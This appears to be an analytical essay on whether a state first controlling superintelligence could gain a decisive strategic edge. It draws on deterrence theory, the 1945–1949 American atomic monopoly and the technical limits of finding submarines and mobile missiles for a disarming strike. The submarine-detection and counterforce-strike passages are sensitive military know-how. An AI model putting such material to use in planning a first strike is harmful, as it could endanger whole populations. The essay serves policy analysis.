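# Would the first state to control superintelligence gain a decisive advantage in military, cryptographic and biological defence?

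## What it would mean for a lead in superintelligence to be decisive

Superintelligence is a hypothetical form of artificial intelligence (AI) that would far exceed people at nearly all cognitive tasks, including research and engineering. Some strategists argue that the first state to control one, the first mover, could neutralise its rivals' weapons, read their encrypted communications and shield its own population from biological attack. Others reply that these advances would take too long to deploy, or that rivals would counter them or soon acquire them too. Much depends on the lead, which is the time between the first mover reaching an AI capability and a rival matching it.

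The claim already shapes policy. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence, or AGI (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). AGI would match the most competent people at most cognitive tasks and superintelligence would far exceed them, though writers on strategy often use "AGI" for both. In exercises run by RAND, an American research organisation, participants advised the US government on the arrival of AGI. Those who thought AGI gave a first-mover advantage pressed for a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025, *Infinite Potential*). *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*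 (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) treats an all-out race driven by this expectation as a serious security risk in itself.

### Deterrence and the second strike

A first mover would hold a decisive strategic advantage if its superiority would let it dominate all rivals should it choose to. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Against a state without nuclear weapons, superiority in ordinary arms might well be enough. A nuclear state is harder to dominate because it can retaliate with the nuclear weapons that survive an enemy's first attack, which is called a second strike. A state that keeps some warheads on submarines at sea, or on trucks that move around, can expect a few to survive almost any attack. An enemy who expects retaliation to do more harm than the attack would gain has good reason to hold back, an effect strategists call deterrence.

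In his chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, the political scientist James Fearon explains that nuclear weapons let a state devastate an enemy's population without first defeating its army. North Korea has less than half the population of South Korea and 7 percent that of the United States, and its economy is tiny compared with either. Yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion, and America's far larger arsenal has given Washington no noticeable power to halt North Korea's weapons programme. Fearon likens war before 1945 to a wrestling match, decided by strength and skill, and a crisis between nuclear states to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. How much a state cares about the stakes therefore matters at least as much as its strength.

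Retaliation deters an attacker only if three conditions hold, according to the blogger pimpale in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*: the victim's leaders must be able and willing to order it, enough weapons must survive to carry it out, and it must do harm that the attacker cares about. A disarming first strike, meant to destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival can use them, would remove the second condition. Killing the leadership might remove the first, and a missile shield or shelters for a whole population would weaken the third. The first state to control superintelligence would face the same retaliation as any other attacker unless it undermined at least one of these conditions.

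### How the claim developed

The idea of a decisive lead began as an argument about machine design. I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still. He called the result an intelligence explosion. Extending his argument to the balance of power between states requires several more premises.

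In 2005 Bostrom described a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, and in *Superintelligence* he tied decisive strategic advantage to the ability to create one. He distinguished having such an advantage from being willing to use it. By contrast, pimpale would count willingness as part of the advantage, because an advantage its holder would never use hardly counts. pimpale's example is an engineered disease that killed 99 percent of humanity, which might tempt a terrorist group but which no democracy could treat as an option. Bostrom's distinction is more useful here because it allows for a state that could dominate others but chooses not to. A state's reasons not to use a weapon still matter, though, because other states will not submit to a threat they do not believe.

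Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the boldest version of the claim in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He imagines billions of automated scientists and engineers compressing a century of military progress into less than a decade. His main historical example is the Gulf War of 1991, in which he credits the American-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years over Iraq. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 dead and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner expects a lead of one to three years in superintelligence to be equally decisive, and he thinks it would probably make it possible to destroy an adversary's nuclear deterrent. He adds that a lead of months might be enough if AI progress were fast enough.

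The Gulf War shows what superior weapons can do once an army has them. It is poor evidence of how quickly a state could build such weapons and learn to use them, because the coalition had spent decades doing both. It is also poor evidence of how they would fare against a state that could retaliate with nuclear weapons, because Iraq had none.

RAND researchers took up the idea more cautiously the next year. *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025), Senate subcommittee testimony drawn from a paper Mitre wrote with Joel Predd, lists the sudden appearance of a decisive "wonder weapon" first. Its example is a "splendid first cyber strike", an attack so thorough that the victim could not retaliate by cyber means, though this falls well short of disarming a nuclear power. The second problem is a slower shift in the balance of power. Mitre observes that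 the history of military innovation favours the states best able to adopt a technology over the one that invents it.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) divides the possible advantages into two tiers. Subnuclear dominance is overwhelming superiority in everything except the ability to stop nuclear retaliation. It could come from a cyberweapon that suddenly destroyed a country's critical infrastructure, new kinds of drone, or devices that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. A strategic monopoly would also cancel rivals' nuclear deterrents, leaving them subject to the holder's will. It might come from sensors that expose submarines by making the ocean "transparent", systems that pinpoint every mobile missile launcher, or a missile defence that stops a retaliatory strike. Hendrycks and his co-authors think such a monopoly is possible in principle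 but expect rivals to sabotage any project that came close to one.

The distinction matters because the meaning of "decisive" often shifts from one tier to the other. Against a nuclear-armed rival, only a strategic monopoly meets Bostrom's standard. Codebreaking and vaccines alone would fall short of it. A vaccine does not protect a city from nuclear attack, and reading a government's messages does not stop its missiles unless the messages reveal where the missiles are or how to block the order to fire them.

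### The argument in four steps

Without its illustrations, the case for a decisive lead runs as follows.

1. A lead in AI speeds up research.
2. Faster research yields military, cryptographic or biological capabilities that rivals lack.
3. The first mover fields them before rivals adapt.
4. The first mover can then use them, or threaten to, at a cost it will accept.

A lead in superintelligence is decisive only if four steps all hold. The leading state must make a discovery, such as new physics, turn it into a weapon, get that weapon to its armed forces before the rival has built a countermeasure, and be willing to rely on it. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each step has an 80 percent chance of holding once the earlier ones have held. The chance that all four hold is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 percent. At 50 percent for each step, it drops to about 6 percent.

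Proponents can fairly reply to this arithmetic that a superintelligence might offer many candidate weapons, and only one has to work. Variety helps with the second and third steps but much less with the fourth, because a leader who means to disarm a nuclear state must settle on a specific plan, and that plan fails if it finds all the submarines but misses the mobile launchers.

The questions to ask about any proposed weapon, codebreaking method or medical defence are whether it is possible, whether the first mover could field it before rivals respond, whether a leader could trust it enough to act, and whether the lead would last.

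Feasibility covers the first two steps. The evidence that superhuman AI would speed up research is mostly expert opinion. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts. More than half saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. Nobody has experience of such an event, so the figure is weak evidence. Other bottlenecks may also remain even if thinking gets faster. As pimpale notes, a wonder weapon may need large amounts of power and slow, costly physical experiments as well as intelligence.

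The sceptics are most persuasive on how long new weapons take to field. An essay from the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point, notes that broadly useful technologies such as electricity and the internet took years or decades to spread. Fearon argues that even with a brilliant design for drone swarms, someone must still build the factories, and an army must then reorganise itself around the drones through thousands of small decisions on which its branches disagree. Aschenbrenner replies that robots could build and staff the factories, and that some weapons need no factory. An AI with superhuman hacking skills, for example, he says, could attack a rival's military over existing networks, perhaps before anyone had deployed it widely. If he is right about hacking, the delays that hold back missiles and drones would matter much less in cyberwar.

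A state capable of a successful disarming strike might still not attempt one, because it could not know beforehand that the strike would work. The strike happens once, against an enemy who is trying to hide, and no one can rehearse it on the real target. Fearon does not see how even a superintelligence could reliably estimate the chance of success for an operation with thousands of uncertain steps and no realistic test. Simulations would help, but they rely on assumptions about the things the attacker does not know.

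How long the lead lasts limits what the leading state can do with it. Five years might be enough to build and test a new arsenal, but five months might allow only a cyberattack. Theft could shorten the lead drastically, and Aschenbrenner himself warned that China could steal the key algorithms, or the finished model, from poorly guarded American companies. The leading state may also not know how far ahead it is. Leads in the contest between hiding nuclear forces and finding them are likely to be "both fleeting and hard to assess in real time", according to the Modern War Institute essay.

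### How much may one assume?

Any judgement of feasibility depends on what one assumes a superintelligence can do, and there is disagreement about how to choose those assumptions. Fearon complains of "AGI Calvinball", in which people meet each objection by assuming a new ability. The name comes from a game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they go. One assumption is that AGI could take over a rival's nuclear command and control (the people, sensors, networks and procedures through which a state orders and carries out a launch), but the rival can disconnect those systems from outside networks. Another is that AGI could brainwash or blackmail the people who run them. Fearon admits that he has no answer to that, though he doubts that nuclear weapons would be among the five worst problems in such a world. A third is that AGI could provide a perfect missile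 shield. The rival might then smuggle small bombs across the border with drug shipments, an objection that someone will meet by assuming that AGI can catch every smuggler.

If we admit every capability that physics allows, he argues, the threats are infinite and discussing policy is pointless. The only rational course would be to destroy all work on AI everywhere, by force if necessary. Racing to build superintelligence first would make little sense, since no safeguard could make one's own government trustworthy with such powers.

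Fearon therefore proposes some limits, which he concedes are loose. The laws of physics forbid travel faster than light, but few of the weapons that strategists worry about would break a physical law. Randomisation is a stronger limit. If a general chooses a line of attack by tossing a coin in private, no machine can foresee the choice, because it lacks the data to predict the toss. This protects future decisions but would not hide a submarine already at sea from a sensor able to detect it. Missing information is the most important limit, since nobody can compute the outcome of a complex, unprecedented event without the necessary facts, and it bears directly on whether a leader could trust a disarming strike. Fearon also doubts that intelligence can resolve the conflicts of interest that slow large organisations. That limit would weaken if machines took over most of the work.

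Rendall and colleagues object to Fearon's passing remark that one cannot constructively define something which, by hypothesis, we cannot now conceive of. They argue that a threat that is hard to conceive need not be improbable. Viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet biological warfare turned out to be a real danger. This is logically right, and it should discourage anyone from declaring a decisive advantage impossible, but it does not refute the limits Fearon describes. The objection also comes from a passage about people losing control of AI, a danger on which Fearon says he has no considered view. On the narrower question of whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear state, Rendall and colleagues suggest that human speculation may be like gorillas pondering how people might defeat them.

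The comparison gives no reason to expect success, but it doesn't justify confidence in failure either, because nobody can estimate how long it would take to field a weapon that nobody can describe. pimpale suggests looking at known technologies instead. An early superintelligence would probably reach the technologies that people already foresee before the unimaginable ones, and a state that found one workable route to dominance would have strong reasons to take it at once, before its rivals caught up. pimpale's example is H. G. Wells, who described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, some thirty years before anyone built one. One successful prediction is weak support for a general rule, and Wells got the mechanism wrong, but he did identify the energy source that would give one country, for four years, a weapon no rival had.

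## The American atomic monopoly of 1945–1949 and what superiority could compel

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from August 1945, when it destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, until the Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949. This is the closest historical case to a first mover with a revolutionary weapon. America's main rival was hostile, still recovering from the Second World War and unable to retaliate with nuclear weapons. Yet during those four years the Soviet Union tightened its control over Eastern Europe, blockaded Berlin and built its own bomb, and the United States did not attack it.

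### A small and unready arsenal

In September 1945 the US Army Air Forces asked for at least 123 atomic bombs and ideally 466, but the country had enough nuclear material for only one or two. Production stayed slow for years, according to the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*, the source of the lower American count below. The higher count is from Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*. The two may differ partly because they refer to different times of year, since the department's figure of 50 bombs for 1948 matches the components on hand that June. The Soviet estimates are from *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, a list published by CNDP, an Indian disarmament coalition.

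| Year | American bombs, lower count | American bombs, higher count | Soviet bombs, estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 | 0 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 | 0 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 | 0 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 | 1 |
| 1950 | 299 | 369 | 5 |

Even these numbers overstate the arsenal's strength. In early 1947 the stockpile probably consisted of unassembled parts for seven bombs. A trained team needed two days to put one together, and the wartime teams had gone back to civilian life. At the start of 1948 the Air Force had 32 working bombers that could carry the standard plutonium bomb, all at one base in New Mexico, and only six crews qualified to fly atomic missions. Up to a fifth of the target cities were so far away that crews could not have flown home after bombing them.

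The crews also could not reliably hit a city. In January 1949 General Curtis LeMay, the new head of Strategic Air Command, ordered a practice attack on an air base near Dayton, Ohio, at night and at wartime altitude. The crews had maps of Dayton from 1938, which were better than their maps of the Soviet Union. In two-thirds of the 303 simulated attacks, they missed by more than 7,000 feet. The average error was 10,000 feet, far enough to leave the target unharmed.

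Very few people knew how many atomic bombs the United States had. Planners drafting an atomic attack in July 1947 assumed they had 100 to 200 bombs, and President Harry Truman was shocked that year to learn how few there were. Senator Brien McMahon, principal author of the law that put atomic weapons under civilian control, complained in a 1949 speech that almost nobody could say whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) reproduces his remarks.

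Norris, Cochran and Arkin date the first mass-produced bomb to March 1949, only five months before the Soviet test. By the lower count, the stockpile more than tripled between 1948 and 1949. For most of its monopoly, the United States therefore had too few bombs to exploit its lead fully, and it built a larger arsenal only shortly before that lead ended. The first state to control superintelligence could likewise lose most of its lead before it had enough weapons to exploit it, if making them required new factories.

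### What planners expected an attack to achieve

In January 1949 the American Joint Chiefs of Staff approved a war plan, called Trojan, to drop 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. Strategic Air Command hoped to finish the bombing in about 30 days. James Forrestal, the Secretary of Defense, doubted that bombing could win a war, and a committee of six officers from all three services examined whether it could.

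Harmon, Rice and colleagues (1949), in *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*, assumed that every bomb would reach its target, because the chances of delivery were outside their remit. On that generous assumption, they expected the attack to kill up to 2.7 million people, injure another 4 million and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent, though the Soviet Union could eventually repair the damage. They thought the attack would not by itself bring surrender and would make most Soviet citizens more willing to fight. Soviet armies could still advance rapidly into parts of Western Europe and the Middle East, although fuel shortages would gradually slow them.

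The officers still called the bomb the only means of doing rapid and serious damage to the Soviet war effort, and they wanted the Air Force to be ready to deliver as many as possible. In July the Joint Chiefs broadly agreed, adding that the oil industry would suffer much more than the average and that the predictions about morale were only informed opinion. Both judgements were guesses about an attack without precedent, but they show that the people who would have carried out an atomic offensive expected it to begin a long war.

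That war would have started badly in Europe. American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union could mobilise 245 divisions and overrun most of the continent in about 45 days. The United States had meanwhile cut its army from more than 8 million people to under a million by mid-1947, and it kept a single division in Europe. Historians have since argued that these estimates exaggerated Soviet strength, but they were the estimates Truman had. In effect, the Soviet Union could use the threat of a conventional invasion of Western Europe as leverage against the United States.

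### Bargaining with a monopoly

The United States first tried to turn its lead into an international agreement. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with an American plan for an international authority to control all atomic resources. The authority would inspect every country, and no state could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would hand over its bombs only once these controls worked. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and objected to both the inspections and the loss of its veto. By the end of the year the talks had stalled. The monopoly did not secure Soviet consent, but this is a weak test of what it could compel, because the United States made its offer without a threat.

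The Berlin blockade is a stronger test. In June 1948 the Soviet Union cut the roads, railways and canals to the western half of the city, which lay deep inside the Soviet zone of occupied Germany. Joseph Stalin had no atomic bombs and was challenging a country that did. Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, but the only B-29s fitted to carry the plutonium bomb belonged to a group based in New Mexico. American and British aircraft flew in food and coal for almost a year, until the Soviet Union lifted the blockade in May 1949.

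The bomb did not deter Stalin from blockading Berlin. It may have made him unwilling to shoot down the transport planes, but the prospect of a conventional war with the United States and Britain could have had the same effect, and the outcome does not show how much each mattered. The airlift did not depend on atomic weapons.

### How the Soviet Union caught up

American intelligence badly overestimated how long the monopoly would last. In March 1948 the Joint Intelligence Committee thought that the Soviet Union could test a bomb in mid-1950 at the earliest and would most probably do so in mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, a year before the earliest date and four years before the most probable one. American aircraft detected radioactive debris a few days later, and Truman announced the test on 23 September.

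Spies helped the Soviet Union end the American monopoly in 1949. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist with the British team at Los Alamos, where the bomb was designed, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium weapon in 1945. Theodore Hall, a young American physicist there, independently passed on design information. The first Soviet bomb was a close copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki. Soviet physicists had a lighter and more powerful design of their own, which they tested in 1951, but the programme's political leaders wanted to start with a design that had already worked. The historian David Holloway estimated in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that without espionage the Soviet Union could have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952. If so, the spies shortened the monopoly by only about two or three years.

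The bombing of Hiroshima had also revealed the most valuable fact, that an atomic bomb was possible. Until then, any government considering an atomic programme had to risk enormous sums on a weapon that might never work. Days after the bombings, the US government published the Smyth Report, a general account of the project that described how it had produced its nuclear material but not how to design a bomb. In the Franck Report of June 1945, a group of physicists from the project had warned that the United States could not keep these discoveries secret indefinitely.

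The Soviet Union could not get uranium from spies or published reports. It still had to find ore, build a reactor and extract plutonium, which took much of the four years. A thief with a stolen AI model would need only enough computers to run it.

### Proposals for preventive war

Some people wanted to use the monopoly before it ended, through threats or preventive war (attacking a rival to stop it from becoming dangerous later). General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, wrote after the war that a "ruthlessly realistic" United States would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before it became a threat. In 1948 Winston Churchill, then Britain's opposition leader, suggested privately to the American ambassador that the West should threaten to raze Soviet cities unless the Soviet Union withdrew from Berlin and eastern Germany.

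People have long disputed whether the philosopher Bertrand Russell belongs in this group. Russell believed that only a world government with control of all atomic weapons could prevent a nuclear war. Between 1945 and 1948 he argued that the West should threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control. In a letter of May 1948 he predicted that the Soviet Union would devastate Western Europe in such a war, but he thought it would still be worth fighting. That November newspapers reported a talk he gave at Westminster School in London as a call to attack, and he protested that they had misunderstood him. In 1953 he dismissed the whole story as a Communist invention. In 1959 he told the BBC interviewer John Freeman that he had wanted to put great pressure on the Soviet Union to accept the Baruch Plan, and had thought that war might be necessary if it kept refusing.

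The record supports Russell's defenders, who say he proposed an ultimatum that he expected to succeed, not a surprise attack. But his critics are right that anyone who sincerely makes such a threat has accepted war if it fails. Any first mover that tried to coerce its rivals would also have to either bluff or accept the risk of war, and a bluff would work only as long as the rivals believed it.

Washington adopted none of these ideas. In 1948 it officially ruled out starting a war with the Soviet Union. The National Security Council's *NSC 68* (1950), a secret review of American strategy, considered preventive war and rejected it. It argued that an atomic attack alone would probably not make the Soviet leaders surrender, and that they could still take over most of Europe and Asia. Many Americans would also find a surprise attack repugnant.

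The government acted on its rejection of preventive war. In August 1950 Francis Matthews, the Secretary of the Navy, proposed in a speech that Americans become "aggressors for peace", and the administration disowned him. A few days later the Air Force suspended General Orvil Anderson, head of its war college, after he told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet Union's atomic sites within a week.

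### Which restraints would last

The shortage of bombs explains why the United States did not attack in 1946 or 1947, but not why it held back in the years that followed. NSC 68 treated a Soviet stockpile of 200 bombs as the point of serious danger, because 100 of them might reach their targets in the United States, according to the extract in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nitze's "Bludgeon"*. The Soviet Union had 120 bombs in 1953 and did not reach 200 until 1955, according to the CNDP list. The United States had 1,169 by 1953, on the Department of Energy's count. American leaders therefore had several years in which they could have struck with a large arsenal before the Soviet Union could do comparable damage in return.

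Scarcity would restrain a state that controlled superintelligence if the state's advantage depended on hardware, such as thousands of ocean sensors or missile interceptors, but hardly at all if it came from a cyberweapon, which costs almost nothing to copy.

The danger to Western Europe is a better explanation, because it lasted throughout the period. In 1948 the Soviet Union could threaten America's allies but hardly America itself, and that was enough to make the likely losses look too great, even if America won. Fear of retaliation would restrain a modern first mover more strongly, because a nuclear-armed rival can destroy the first mover's own cities. Superintelligence would remove this restraint only if it let the first mover disarm the rival or block its retaliation.

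Political and moral limits are harder to measure. In May 1948 Truman asked for a war plan that did not use atomic bombs, because the world might outlaw them before a war began or the American people might not permit their use for aggressive purposes. Forrestal told the Joint Chiefs in July to ignore the request. Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, said in a 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez that American leaders did not think the public would tolerate a pre-emptive nuclear strike, and that they did not want to start another war or be seen as the aggressor.

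These scruples were probably real, but a president who would not kill 2.7 million people to prevent a future threat might still be willing to disable a rival's missiles if nobody had to die. The scruples also did not rule out every kind of attack, since American officials considered striking China's nuclear programme in the 1960s. Other governments may have fewer scruples. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay on AI and nuclear deterrence, argues in a reply to a reader's comment that a state that cares about its citizens will want to be nearly certain of escaping retaliation before it attacks, whereas one willing to lose them can act on a smaller advantage.

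### Bidding in risk

Once the Soviet Union could retaliate in strength, the stronger side would no longer simply win a war between the two countries. In the terms of Fearon's chapter in Kreps and colleagues, the contest had changed from a wrestling match to an auction in risk. A state that is losing on the battlefield can still bid by putting its missiles on alert, or even using one weapon, and leaving the winning side to decide whether to go on.

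Suppose a leader thinks a nuclear war would be 100 times as bad as winning a dispute would be good. A 1 percent risk of nuclear war then cancels the gain from winning, and at any higher risk the leader does better to stop. If the other side stands to lose its territory or its government, it may rationally accept a risk of 20 or 30 percent. Superiority in tanks, drones or economic size changes this calculation only if it reduces the damage from retaliation.

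Fearon argues that before nuclear weapons existed, a country like North Korea would have been helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it. Today Kim Jong Un has nuclear weapons and plausibly cares more about staying in power than the United States, China or South Korea cares about removing him, so he would run greater risks than any of them. Fearon infers that a state that used AI to become enormously rich would gain no useful military advantage over a nuclear-armed opponent.

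North Korea shows that a weak state can resist a strong one by holding a city hostage, but it does not show how much of that resistance comes from nuclear weapons. The United States decided against bombing North Korea's main nuclear site in 1994, twelve years before the North first tested a nuclear device, partly because the North could devastate Seoul, the South Korean capital, with ordinary artillery. Fearon himself notes that Seoul remains exposed to non-nuclear missiles. The Soviet Union had held Western Europe hostage in much the same way in 1948.

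Fearon accepts that superiority below the nuclear level can be useful. A state with the best AI-guided weapons might seize disputed land from a country without nuclear weapons, much as the early use of drones helped Azerbaijan take Nagorno-Karabakh. It might even take land from a nuclear power that did not care enough about the land to run a serious risk of nuclear war.

### Small concessions and economic decline

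A patient first mover could try to build on that exception. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that such a state could make a series of demands, each too small to be worth a nuclear war, until its rival had given up most of what mattered. In the essay's example, the United States wants China to accept Taiwan's independence. It uses AI to build overwhelming conventional forces around the island, while propaganda persuades the Chinese elite that a war would end in humiliating defeat. Untraceable automated attacks slow China's industry and military research, which widens the American lead before the next demand.

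Fearon's auction helps to explain why this might work. When the prize is small, the weaker side is also unwilling to risk much for it. But a government that recognises the pattern will resist the first demand as the beginning of a series. The essay acknowledges that nobody can reliably predict when a demand will become worth a nuclear war, because that may depend on a leader's fear of losing power or sense of personal honour. A first mover that misjudged this once could lose everything it had gained. According to the essay, AI might simulate or manipulate the rival's decisions, but leaders with their own AI advisers would probably be much harder to manipulate.

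In the Berlin blockade, the Soviet Union, which had no atomic bombs, chose a demand too limited for the United States to answer with atomic war. The demand failed because the Western powers had an equally limited response, which was to supply the city by air. Small demands are most dangerous to a state that can resist only with nuclear weapons, and one state's enormous lead in AI could put a rival in that position.

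The first mover might also make no demands and simply outgrow its rival. The essay points to the Soviet Union, which the United States never defeated in war. The cost of the arms race contributed to the country's political collapse in 1991, which its thousands of warheads did not prevent. Nuclear threats work against an enemy who wants something, but they are little help to a government whose economy is failing and whose people no longer support it.

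According to the essay, this would probably fail against China, whose own AI industry would let it modernise its economy and keep improving its nuclear forces. The essay describes Russia as more vulnerable because it has almost no capacity to compete in AI. If the United States and China filled their territory with factories that could build more factories, Russia would lose most of the influence it gets from oil and trade, leaving it with little besides its warheads. Smaller nuclear states could become dependent even sooner.

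The mechanism is plausible, but the Soviet case is weak evidence that it would give a first mover control over its rival. Historians disagree about how much the arms race contributed to the Soviet collapse, compared with the failures of central planning and Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms. The collapse also came 42 years after the first Soviet nuclear test, so a first mover would need AI to cause decades' worth of relative decline in its rival before its lead ended. Even then, the United States did not gain control over Russia, which inherited most of the Soviet arsenal. The US economy is now about 15 times the size of Russia's, Winter-Levy told Rodriguez, yet the United States has limited leverage over Russia on the issues that matter most to Russia, because Russia can always threaten to raise the risk of nuclear war.

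## Finding and destroying submarines and mobile missiles

Russia can make that threat because no other state could destroy all its nuclear weapons at once. A disarming first strike would have to hit missile silos, bombers, mobile launchers and submarines almost simultaneously, before surviving crews could fire. Most of these targets are easy to find, so whether AI could make such a strike possible depends largely on the hard ones, submarines at sea and missiles carried on trucks.

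### What the attacker must destroy

Russia has about 4,400 nuclear warheads, according to *Russian Nuclear Weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons* gives a 2025 estimate of about 1,718 deployed warheads. China has about 600 warheads, according to a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists estimate reported in *China Nuclear Forces Expanding Rapidly*. American intelligence agencies think China may have 1,000 by 2030, according to the Arms Control Association's *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity*.

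Silos do not move, but destroying one takes almost a direct hit, and its crew may fire before the attacker's warheads arrive, which strategists call launch on warning. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that about 2,100 American, Russian, British and French warheads are on high alert. The Arms Control Association reports that China has missiles in about 100 of the roughly 320 silos in its new north-western fields. An attacker who cannot tell which silos are empty has to hit them all.

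Govind Pimpale, who works on AI policy at the Foundation for American Innovation think tank, describes in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* how an attacker might destroy a state's missiles before it could launch them on warning. A missile fired on a low, flat path from a submarine near the coast could reach inland targets in under 10 minutes. He thinks leaders would need at least 15 minutes to assess the warning and order a response. Cyberattacks on the command system might delay them further.

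Bombers are the easiest targets in peacetime, when they stand on known airfields. Russia has roughly 200 mobile launchers for its intercontinental missiles. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), China has about 28 for the DF-41, one of its newest, as well as launchers for older types. The Bulletin also lists 300 Chinese launchers for the DF-26, which has a range of 4,000 kilometres, but only about 100 nuclear warheads for them. The DF-26 can also carry a conventional warhead, so an attacker might have to destroy all 300 launchers to eliminate those 100 nuclear warheads.

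Russia has about a dozen missile submarines and China about six, and some are always in port. In 2025 Russia had four of its older Delta IV submarines in service and a fifth in overhaul. The four carried 256 warheads, or 64 each, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025). China's submarines used to carry the JL-2 missile, which could reach Alaska and Hawaii from waters near China but not the continental United States. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) reports that the Pentagon thinks they now all carry the longer-range JL-3. The longer range lets them threaten more of the United States from waters the Chinese navy can protect.

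The attacker's best chance is a surprise attack in peacetime, when Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrison and most of their submarines in port. Only a few submarines would then be missing from the target list. Pimpale considers this the most feasible plan, but it would take months of coordination between services. If Russia or China learned of it through a single leak, or saw bombers and tanker aircraft getting ready, they could move their launchers onto the roads and their submarines to sea.

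### How navies find submarines

Seawater blocks radar and most other electromagnetic signals within a short distance. Low-frequency sound travels much further, so navies mainly search by listening. Passive sonar uses underwater microphones to detect the noise of a submarine's machinery and propeller. During the Cold War the United States laid lines of these microphones between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, where Soviet submarines had to pass to get within missile range of America. Sound there can travel hundreds of miles because a layer of the deep ocean traps it. The microphones gave only a submarine's rough position, so aircraft and attack submarines then searched for its exact location.

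By the 1980s Soviet submarines could hit America with missiles from waters near the Soviet coast. The United States tracked them there with towed microphones and tapped Soviet undersea cables. Pimpale quotes the commander of the US Pacific Fleet at the time as saying "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were". This is the best evidence that a navy can track a rival's entire fleet of missile submarines, although it relies on the commander's own account, and he never had to attack the submarines.

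The United States has probably lost that ability, because submarines have become much quieter. Winter-Levy told Rodriguez that they can be so hard to detect that they sometimes collide underwater. More sensitive microphones help little, since they also pick up more background noise, which shipping increases every year. Machine learning can extract fainter signals from the noise, but Pimpale doubts that this alone would end the submarines' advantage. Active sonar can find even a silent submarine by sending out a pulse and detecting the echo. However, its range is only about 50 to 100 kilometres, and the pulse reveals the searching ship's position.

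A submarine's metal hull also disturbs the Earth's magnetic field. Ordinary detectors can pick up the disturbance from a few hundred metres away, and in 2017 China developed a superconducting detector with a claimed range of 6 kilometres. The effect weakens with the cube of distance, so a detector has to be 1,000 times as sensitive to work ten times as far away. Navies can use magnetic sensors to confirm the position of a submarine they have already roughly located, but not to search an ocean.

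Satellites can search for submarines, at least in principle. A moving submarine leaves a faint wake on the surface, which radar satellites can sometimes detect, even at night and through cloud. The wake is easiest to see when the submarine is shallow or fast, so a captain can hide it by going deep and slow. Lidar, which times the reflections of laser pulses, can find a stationary submarine down to about 200 metres, and China is trying to extend that to 500 metres. Clouds block lidar, and sea ice, under which Russian submarines often patrol, blocks both lidar and radar.

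The most speculative method is to detect neutrinos, particles emitted by a submarine's nuclear reactor. They pass through almost anything, so no shield can stop them, but this also makes them extremely hard to detect. The Super-Kamiokande detector in Japan uses about 50,000 tons of water. Pimpale is more hopeful because physicists have recently detected reactor neutrinos with a target of only 3 kilograms. But their detector was about 20 metres from the core of a Swiss power station, and at 20 kilometres the signal would be a million times weaker.

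Seabed sensors could report a submarine passing through a strait, and underwater drones could then follow it. Drones would be faster to build than attack submarines and harder to notice. But small drones have little room for batteries, diesel engines are noisy, and a drone's own motor interferes with its sensors. Reporting a position is also difficult, because radio hardly penetrates seawater. The political scientist Michael Horowitz (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that watching even British and Chinese submarines, which have to pass through known straits, would take so many sensors that it would require advances in batteries and miniature electronics as well as AI. A captain who suspects a drone is following can also lead it past friendly warships, a manoeuvre Soviet sailors called "delousing".

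### A submarine lost for a day

Losing contact with a submarine matters because the area to search grows with the square of the time since the last contact. After 24 hours, a submarine travelling at 5 knots could be anywhere within 120 nautical miles of its last known position. That circle covers about 45,000 square nautical miles, roughly the size of England and Wales. After two days, the area is four times as large.

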